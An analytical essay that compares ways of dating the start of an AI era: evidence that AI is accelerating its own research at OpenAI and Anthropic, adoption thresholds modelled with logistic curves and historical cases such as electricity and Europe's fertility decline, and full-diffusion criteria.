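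OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classes Astra as High for self-improvement and Sol as below High, and calls Astra the first model at that level it has released outside the company. The Random Archivist describes one of the tests, in which the models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Astra cut the training time by 43% on average and Sol by 15%. The classification dates from a release, so OpenAI may have had a model at that level for some time before November.

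#### From code to research

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that each researcher's total output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that some colleagues disagree. The Decoder considers the real productivity gain unclear.

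Surveys of researchers give higher estimates of the speed-up, but not more accurate ones. METR (2026), reporting on its survey of technical workers, notes that people had overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research and did not think the evidence supported the company's conclusion. It objected that the staff survey was small and badly framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility, important for dating, that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it.

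### Whether progress has sped up

A direct way to look for acceleration is to plot AI capability against time. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress accelerated in April 2024. Since then, the best models' scores have risen by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before.

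Dating the era by AI's speed-up of its own development requires showing that AI caused an acceleration, because people's new ideas can also cause one. Acceleration alone would put the start in the spring of 2024, but AI can hardly have caused that break in the trend. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out only in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even then estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. *METR Time Horizons* connects the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 with new methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

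Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's test as the point at which the company's AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

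METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave it test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

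METR's figure is the best evidence of acceleration so far, partly because outsiders could not have found it. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, without a lasting change of pace.

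The size of the speed-up also depends on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, describes two estimates that Anthropic published after Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold increase. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a 4.28-fold increase. The second estimate is based on a two-month jump, so the first is safer to use. METR's later estimate is also close to the first.

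METR lists other reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than on other tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder than measuring it. METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Earlier in the year, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the jump at Mythos Preview. These views are compatible, since METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time and its 80% refers to October. But readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish,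 a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

These numbers may not meet Anthropic's test. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. On that reading, the company was still below the threshold in October. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic had not given its own answer by early November, although McCandlish promised one within weeks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public risk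 report of August understated the acceleration at the time. People who accept the same test and have seen much of the same data can therefore differ by several months on when the threshold was crossed.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

The rate of progress could double without the loop sustaining itself. In the formula above, if good agents cause a one-time jump in laboratories' research effort, growth also jumps, then declines as ideas get harder to find. This would still meet Anthropic's test if the faster pace lasted long enough.

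Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether it is. Their condition multiplies three quantities and asks whether the result exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to a divided by b in the formula. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient, meaning that they need less computing power for the same result. The calculation goes as follows:

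- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.
- Across past models, capability responds to efficiency with a strength of about 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index.
- The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

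To estimate how much each point adds to productivity in practice, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below 15%. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

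I would not put much weight on the verdict, because changing one input reverses it. Besides the tripling of algorithmic efficiency, the paper lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% a point, which 9% meets. But if AI has only doubled researchers' output, which is Kwa's lower bound, the 9% drops to about 4% and the loop fails again.

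An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of research effort to be rising. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at 12 times what it would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the two models were less than about five index points apart, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company in the same proportion.

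More direct evidence suggests that agents are not yet doing the hard part of AI research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the apples on the lower branches and leaves the rest to people. METR ran a similar test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that six AI models, starting from a highly optimised version and with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions. Astra's 43% looks far better, but Astra may have started from code with more easy improvements left to make. The writer Ramez Naam made a related point in September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he read OpenAI's results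 on real research tasks as flat.

Even a loop that passes the test may not pass it for long. If training a model involves two steps that take equal time, and AI can speed up only one of them, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it is limited by a part of the work that AI can't yet improve. METR saw no sign in November of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and said it had no confidence in the conclusion.

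The loop may also become self-sustaining without anyone being able to tell at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. The process sustains itself if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next round, and dies down if it leads to fewer. An epidemic whose reproduction number has just passed 1 is hard to notice at first, while a large outbreak can come from many separate arrivals with hardly any local spread. Similarly, AI research could pass the critical value before anyone sees an acceleration, or move quickly for years without passing it.

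Most forecasts of this transition actually give dates for leadership, a slightly different milestone. In a September 2026 paper, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark has since moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. After METR's report, all six researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless laboratories deliberately slowed down. An AI that does all the research would make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, but b could still exceed a, or chips could run short.

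The loop could also become self-sustaining without changing much outside the laboratories. It requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these are among the easiest to train because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would bring rapid advances in software and mathematics but slow progress in messier work, where there is less good data and success is harder to judge. If that happens, this criterion would date the start of the era to a year when most people's jobs were much the same as before.

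## Dating by a threshold share of people or work affected

The threshold criterion dates the start of the era to the year in which AI affects a chosen share of people or work, such as 10% of workers or half of all firms. Two people who both choose 10% can still arrive at dates years apart if they disagree about what the 10% is a share of or what counts as being affected.

### A share of what, and affected how

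In a hypothetical economy of ten firms and 100 workers, one firm employs 91 people and each of the other nine is a person working alone. The large firm buys an AI system for its whole staff. Forty of them use it every week, for a tenth of their working hours, and the rest ignore it. AI has then reached 10% of firms and 4% of working hours. It has reached 91% of workers if having access is enough, or 40% if only weekly use counts. With a 20% threshold, the era has begun by either measure of workers but not by the share of firms or working hours, even though the facts are the same.

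The share of output could be higher or lower than 4%, depending on how valuable those hours are. A count by sector would give another answer, because one sector can account for most of a country's AI use.

Counts of AI users don't show whether AI has changed anyone's work or income. They leave out a translator who refuses to use AI but loses half her clients to it, and they include someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday. Changes in income are closer to what most people care about, but they are much harder to measure than use, because a researcher has to estimate what the translator would have earned without AI. Researchers therefore often rely on counts of users as a proxy for AI's effects.

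The definition of a user also determines whether a later drop in users could undo the date. The number of people who have ever tried a product can hardly fall, so a threshold based on that number gives an early date that will probably stand. Weekly use can fall if people lose interest, so it could cross a threshold one year and drop back below it the next.

### The logistic curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

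s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t−m)))

Here s is the share of people using the technology at time t, m is the year in which that share reaches half, and k sets the speed. The share grows at the rate k·s·(1−s), so growth is slow when there are few users to spread the technology and again when few people are left to adopt it.

The time between any two shares, p₁ and p₂, is

[logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)]/k

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds that a person is a user. Each year multiplies the odds by e^k, which is about 1.35 if k is 0.3. Going from 1% to 10% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 9, an elevenfold rise, and takes 8 years. Going from 10% to 50% needs only a ninefold rise, so those 40 percentage points take 7.3 years, less time than the first nine points. The last stretch, from 90% to 99%, takes 8 years again.

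| Threshold | Years after 1%, if k = 0.3 | Years after 1%, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 30.6 | 9.2 |

The choice of percentage therefore affects the date less when a technology spreads fast. The dates for 1% and 50% are 15 years apart at the slower speed and under five years apart at the faster one.

Low thresholds are attractive because they give early dates, but survey errors shift those dates far more than they shift dates near the middle of the curve. If some people misunderstand a question and a survey overstates use by half a percentage point, it will show 1% when the true share is 0.5%. With a 1% threshold and k at 0.3, that error dates the start 2.3 years too early. With a 50% threshold, it moves the date by less than a month.

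The formula also assumes that everyone will eventually adopt. If use levels off at 60%, the climb from 10% to 50% takes 10.7 years instead of 7.3. If it levels off at 40%, use never reaches 50%, so that threshold gives no date. The early part of the curve looks much the same whatever the ceiling is, so a forecaster can't easily tell these cases apart while the share is still small.

### Electricity and computers

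Economic historians have already had to choose thresholds for earlier technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares how the American economy responded to electricity and to information technology (IT), which required a start date for each. Both technologies had several famous events that could mark the start. The first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls opened in 1894, but Thomas Edison had invented his light bulb in 1879 and New York had a large power station by 1882. Intel invented the 4004 microprocessor in 1971, but people had already used mainframe computers to predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

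Jovanovic and Rousseau's "General Purpose Technologies" dates the start of an era to when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median sector. For electricity, the paper uses electric motors' share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing industries. For IT, it uses the share of computers and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors. Using the median prevents a single early-adopting industry from setting the start date. Some sectors had IT shares above 5% by 1975, while others adopted little IT until after 1985. The rule gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT, which match the dates of the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant and the microprocessor.

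The match is less impressive than it looks because Jovanovic and Rousseau seem to have derived the percentage from the date, at least for electricity. They found that electricity stood at about 1% in 1894, conceded that this might not be the "right" percentage, and then applied it to IT so that both eras would have a common standard. The date is also approximate, because they found it by drawing a straight line through the 1890s. Accelerating adoption runs below such a line, so the median industry probably reached 1% a little later.

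A larger problem is that 1% of horsepower and 1% of capital are different amounts of change. Electric motors took over most of the work of driving machinery, supplying nearly 70% of horsepower in the median industry by 1929. Computers don't replace buildings and vehicles, so they can transform a business while remaining a small part of its capital. If the threshold were 20%, the electricity era would still start well before 1929, but the IT era would not have started by 2001, the last year in the sector data. A percentage that suits one technology may be far too high or too low for another that is about equally important.

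Measuring a technology's share of *new* capital would change the date again. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite Cummins and Violante, who use that measure to decide whether a technology counts as general-purpose. Old machines stay in factories for years after firms stop buying them, so a new technology reaches any given share of purchases before it reaches that share of the total stock.

The same study gives some reason for caution about the logistic formula. On a logistic curve, the share grows fastest at the midpoint, and the second half of the climb takes as long as the first. Electricity's adoption stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years after the start date, but didn't level off until about 1929. The intervals in the table are therefore rough guides, and someone who has seen only the first half of a real curve may underestimate how long the second half will take.

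Jovanovic and Rousseau treat an era as the period in which a technology is spreading. They end each era when the curve flattens, so their electrification era was over by 1930, although factories and homes have depended on electricity ever since. The full-diffusion criterion would start the electricity era at about the point where they end it.

### The decline in European births

Demographers have faced the same problem on a larger scale. In the 1960s and 1970s, Ansley Coale and his colleagues at Princeton University tried to find out when married couples in each province of Europe began to limit the size of their families. Most of the project's studies dated the start of this transition to the point at which an index of births within marriage had fallen by 10% (Brown and Guinnane 2003, *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition*).

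The index divides the number of births to a province's married women by the number they would have had at the rates for their ages among the Hutterites, a North American religious community with very high and well-documented fertility. If the women had 7,200 babies and would have had 10,000 at Hutterite rates, the index is 0.72, which was about the average before the decline. The transition in that province starts when the index falls to 0.648.

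Coale chose 10% because once the index had fallen that far it never recovered, and in nearly every province it went on to fall by at least half. This is a better argument than Jovanovic and Rousseau had for 1%, because it ties the threshold to the point at which the decline became irreversible. But Coale could find that point only by looking back at hundreds of completed declines, and nobody has a comparable collection of completed AI transitions.

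By this rule, 53% of Europe's administrative areas began their transition between 1890 and 1920. Provinces with very different economies seemed to have changed at nearly the same time. The project's members relied on these dates to conclude that economic conditions had played little part and that new ideas about family size had spread from place to place.

Guinnane, Okun and Trussell (1994), in *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, showed that the index can fail to detect the first stages of a transition, and argued that it cannot support strong claims about timing. One difficulty is that a minority of households may change well before the rest, as Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019) also describe in *Fertility and Modernity*. For example, if couples who limit their families have half as many births as before, the index falls by 10% only when a fifth of all couples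 are doing so.

Other changes can hide even more family limitation from the index. Breast-feeding delays the next pregnancy, and there is scattered evidence that it became less common in Munich and Berlin in the late 19th century. If a change like that raised births to the remaining couples by 5%, the share limiting their families would have to reach 27% before the index registered a start. *The Historical Fertility Transition*, a survey by Guinnane (2010), also reports that in simulations, where researchers know the true answer, the index performed worse than its designers had claimed.

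The date also depends on the size of the area measured. The Princeton study of Germany divided most of Bavaria into seven provinces, each with at least 450,000 people, and dated the decline in most of them to the 1880s or later. Brown and Guinnane (2001), in *The Fertility Transition in Bavaria*, used rural districts that had averaged about 24,000 people in 1852, and looked at the cities separately. They found that 35 of the 188 rural districts and 20 of the 37 cities had already met the 10% rule by 1880, which the provincial averages had concealed. Brown and Guinnane do not claim that this overturns the Princeton project's results for other countries, since they had suitable data only for parts of Germany.

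Averages can hide large changes that affect only a small share of people. If AI halved the earnings of 5% of workers and raised those of another 5% by the same total amount, average earnings would not change. A count of AI users is less exposed to this problem because it records adopters directly, but measures of AI's effects are fully exposed to it.

Demographers later separated the date a fertility decline starts from the evidence that confirms it. A version of the rule for developing countries, reproduced in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), dates the transition from the year of peak fertility, but only if fertility then falls by at least 10%. The AI era could similarly be dated from the year when weekly use began to climb, but only if use later reached, for example, 10% of adults. Such a date is early and fairly safe from false alarms, although nobody can know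 it at the time.

Later fertility declines have also been much faster than earlier ones, according to *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026). If later technologies spread faster too, the choice of threshold percentage will matter less for AI than it did for electricity.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) applied thresholds to AI's capabilities. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing.

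"Readily" here means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their software and working methods to the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task, so a single highly capable system that cost too much to copy would not qualify.

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary" but gives reasons for its rough size. One success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, while by 50% AI might already be changing the world about as much as the transition he wanted to time. He also estimated that 20% of the world's work was worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produced about $100 trillion a year and workers earned about half of that.

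Davidson's timing estimate depends heavily on how much AI contributes to its own development. In his best-guess case, the climb from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if AI contributes nothing and about 5 years if it automates more and more of the research as it improves. When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Those inputs date from 2023 and he thought them very uncertain, so the range is more informative than the median.

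For comparison, a logistic curve that rose from 20% to 99% in 2.9 years would have a k of about 2 and would go from 20% to 50% in eight months. That stretch would probably take somewhat longer in Davidson's model, where progress speeds up along the way, but using 50% as the threshold instead of 20% would still not change the date much. If Davidson is right about the speed, it therefore matters little that his choice of 20% is, as he admits, arbitrary. The choice starts to matter again if the rise takes 12 years or more.

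Davidson's measure, like Karnofsky's clause about the cost of human workers, is about what AI could do rather than how many people it has affected, and his model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. He acknowledges that the percentage would be hard to measure and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks. Weighting tasks by their 2020 values keeps the weights stable but leaves out work invented since then.

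### Counting AI's users

ChatGPT had a reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about 14.5% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. The era of AI use has therefore begun by a 1% or 10% threshold, but not by a 50% threshold. Whether it has begun by a 15% threshold depends on who is counted. ChatGPT's users fall just short of 15% of the whole population, which includes babies and people without an internet connection, but they amount to 20% of the roughly 6 billion people who are online.

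The number of users is uncertain as well. One person may have two accounts, and a family may share one. The count also leaves out people who use only a rival product, which matters most in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. The true share of people who use some AI assistant every week is therefore probably higher than 14.5%. But someone who asks a single question in a week counts as a weekly user, so the figure is a poor measure of how much people use these tools.

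The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could now answer yes. The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%. The United States would therefore have crossed a 15% threshold because the question changed.

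The interval formula shows roughly how many years the change in wording is equivalent to. With k at 0.3, going from 10% to 18% takes 2.3 years. Firms would have passed 15% in early 2025 on the new wording, before the Bureau had asked the new question, but would not pass it until the middle of 2027 on the old wording. Faster adoption would shrink this gap but not eliminate it.

The older question is closer to what economists mean by a technology entering production, while the newer one captures uses in marketing or accounts that may be just as valuable, so neither wording is the correct one. A threshold requires either a single question that stays the same or a period in which the survey includes both versions, so that analysts can convert one series into the other. Whoever sets the threshold should also set the wording in advance.

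The Census figures aren't directly comparable with the shares that Jovanovic and Rousseau used. The Census counts a firm as an adopter if it uses AI at all, so 1% of firms is a much weaker test than theirs, which required computers to make up 1% of a sector's capital. A count of firms also gives a sole trader the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees. If large firms adopt more readily than small ones, the share of people who work for an adopter is higher than the share of firms that have adopted.

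### Whether any threshold can be more than arbitrary

One way to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold is to look for a critical mass, the share above which adoption sustains itself. Some technologies have one because they become more useful as more people use them. Suppose a messaging service costs $10 a month and is worth $50 a month to a person whose friends all use it, but proportionately less if only some do. It is worth paying for once more than 20% of those friends have joined. Users drift away below that level, and new ones keep arriving above it.

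However, the figure depends on the price. If the service cost $5, the critical mass would be 10%, so a threshold that was correct one year could be wrong the next. AI assistants also probably don't have a critical mass of this kind, since a chatbot can help someone with a tax form even if nobody else uses one. Competition might create a critical mass for firms. A law office that drafts every contract by hand can keep its clients while its rivals do the same, but may lose them once enough rivals use AI to cut their fees. The share of rivals needed would differ by industry.

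Coale's point of no return is a related and perhaps more practical idea, because it needs only enough past cases to show the level from which use never falls back, not a theory of why people adopt. Other technologies could supply the cases, but as computers and electric motors show, a percentage may not carry over from one technology to another.

The stronger argument for setting the threshold at a majority is that a period in which most people don't use AI is hard to call the age of AI, whatever happens in laboratories or in a few industries. A weaker argument is that 50% isn't arbitrary, because it is where a logistic curve grows fastest. That is true only if adoption eventually reaches 100%. If it levels off at 60%, growth is fastest at 30%, and nobody can identify the point of peak growth until it has passed.

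Asking whether the median person uses AI is the same as asking whether more than half of people do. When the question is how much people use it, the median can differ from the average. If five workers use AI for 0, 0, 1, 10 and 29 hours a week, the average is 8 hours but the median is 1. The median is a good guide to ordinary experience because a few heavy users can't raise it. But it doesn't settle how much has to change for the median person, which is why Jovanovic and Rousseau also had to set a threshold of 1% for the median sector.

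Whether a threshold is justified depends on what the date is for. A historian describing how most people lived has reason to wait for a majority. A government that has to retrain workers does not, because at the slower speed in the table a majority arrives 15 years after the first 1%, and much of the retraining would be late by then. That government would do better with a low threshold based on lost work or income, even though small shares and losses of this kind are both harder to measure accurately.

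Worldwide AI use is still short of a majority. If the share of humanity using ChatGPT weekly follows a logistic curve from 14.5% towards 100%, it will pass half in about 2032 with a growth rate (k) of 0.3, or around the middle of 2028 with a k of 1. Counting rival products would bring the date forward for AI as a whole, and a ceiling below 100% would push it back. Even then, the median person might use AI only once a week, for a minor task such as finding a recipe.

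## Dating by full diffusion

Under the full-diffusion criterion, the era starts only when the technology has affected nearly everyone it could affect. The argument for waiting so long is that an era describes how people live. A family that lights its house with kerosene isn't living in the age of electricity just because an office in Manhattan has light bulbs. A majority threshold is based on the same idea, but it would let the era begin while nearly half the population still lived as before.

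Electricity is a good case to test this on, because people have had well over a century to adopt it and still haven't finished.

### Electricity since 1882

According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and an electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Under Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1% rule, the electrical era had already begun by then. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The shift took about 45 years, and Devine calls it perhaps the fastest and most complete change in American energy use of its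 time.

For most of those years the motors did little for productivity, because factories used them much as they had used steam. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Only unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, let factories remove the shafts. Engineers could then design single-storey factories with lighter walls and place the machines in the order that materials passed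 through them.

David attributed much of the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). The new layouts also needed architects and engineers with experience of them, who were scarce at first. Power from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

The gains came when firms built new plants in the 1920s. According to figures Devine reproduces, output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years. David and Wright credit other changes as well as electricity: mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and firms had become more careful about whom they hired and kept.

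Farms got electricity much later than factories. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that 85% of non-farm homes had electricity in 1930, but fewer than 10% of farms did. A mile of power line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but about three in the country, so private companies had little interest in building rural lines. The federal government began offering low-interest loans for them in 1935. By 1945, 47.6% of farms had electricity, according to the Census of Agriculture's *Farm Facilities Roads and Farm Machinery* (1945), and by 1960 nearly all did.

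Electricity has not yet reached everyone in the rest of the world. The latest official figures are in *Tracking SDG 7* (2026), an annual report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and three other international agencies. In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, 563 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. Only 5% of people in South Sudan had it, and 13% in Chad. The global access rate has stalled at 92%, and its yearly growth was half that of the previous decade, according to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026). Electricity has therefore still not fully diffused more than 140 years after its first instance.

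Nobody can say when everyone will have electricity. To reach everyone by 2030, the share of people with access would have to rise by 1.35 percentage points a year, more than three times the present pace. At the present pace, connecting the remaining 8% would take until at least 2042. Extrapolating from the number of people without electricity gives a much later date. That number fell by only about 11.5 million in 2024, according to SEforALL's *Universal Energy Access*, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 2081. The two dates differ partly because the population is growing. Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, but the number without electricity there has fallen by only 10 million.

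One objection to this way of counting is that people can be affected by a technology they don't have. By 1929, American farm families who used kerosene lamps were buying clothes and tools from factories that ran on electricity. If such indirect effects count, electricity had reached nearly everyone in the United States about 30 years before the last farms were connected. Counting them is closer to the criterion's wording, but they are harder to measure, and including them weakens the argument for waiting, since these families still had no electric light at home.

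### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) places AI in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI.

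The argument about timing in *AI as Normal Technology* separates steps that people often run together. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates them with legal research. Creating a better language model is invention, building a research tool for lawyers on top of it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. After that, a firm still has to reorganise, perhaps by changing the work it gives junior lawyers or how it bills clients. Each step has its own pace. A laboratory might release a new model every few months, but a firm can't retrain its staff and renegotiate its contracts that often, so faster invention needn't bring the later steps forward by much. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

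Some replies are about the word "normal" rather than the dates. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people could move to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and asks what would be left for them if machines took over brain work too. According to the post, Narayanan allows for something very much like AGI within a few decades. If that is right, the two sides could agree on when each step will happen and still disagree about whether to call the result normal.

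AI may spread faster than electricity did, because electricity's slowest steps were physical. Companies had to string power lines, and owners had to wire houses and rebuild factories, while an AI assistant runs on phones and computers that people already have. About a seventh of humanity was using ChatGPT every week less than four years after its release, whereas electric light had reached 3% of American homes after 17 years.

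AI may also be able to do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas a motor couldn't redraw the plan of a factory. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and it can teach the staff to use it. The shortage of experienced people that held back electrification would then matter much less, and less still as the agents improved.

I find this persuasive for only some of the delays. Someone still has to decide who is liable when an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose, and the agent can't settle that. David also noticed that an office can go on using a bad way of handling information indefinitely, because it doesn't wear out. Factory buildings and machinery do, so their owners eventually have to replace them and can choose a better design.

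Existing devices also don't help people who don't have one. More than two billion people are offline, and most of the 655 million without electricity will probably need grid or solar power before they can use AI regularly. If full diffusion means use by nearly everyone, AI can't reach it long before electricity does, even if AI becomes much more capable.

### Depth of use in 2026

Firms offer a better test of the two positions, since nearly all large ones have the devices and the power. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

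That is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and it resembles the years when factories were fitting motors to their old shafts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The profit question has a yes-or-no answer, so a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would not change the figure. Profit is also a poor measure of how much work has changed. If every accountancy firm used AI to halve its costs and competition forced them all to halve their fees, the work would be very different, but none of them would necessarily report a higher profit. And we would expect to see a single flat year at the start of either slow or fast diffusion.

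Deep use can come quickly, as it did with coding agents at OpenAI between February and August 2026, much faster than any factory electrified. But OpenAI's staff build the technology, and even they still have to step in on many of the longer tasks.

The reply seems right about how fast AI can spread inside a willing firm that already works in software. We don't yet know whether it could spread as fast in a hospital or a building company, and the McKinsey figures give some reason to doubt that this will happen within a year or two. One survey wouldn't change my view much in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point against some of their own supporters in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Interest in their essay had surged after GPT-5's release, apparently because the model disappointed people, and they thought it strange that a single product could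 change anyone's view of where AI was heading.

### Moving targets and late dates

One problem with dating an era by full diffusion is that a technology may never reach everyone. The share of American farms with a telephone fell from 38.7% in 1920 to 25.0% in 1940, according to the Census of Agriculture. Masselus (2024) studied 41 rural communities in Rwanda that had joined the electricity grid up to ten years before. Almost half of the households still had no connection, and the connected households used little electricity and did not use more over time.

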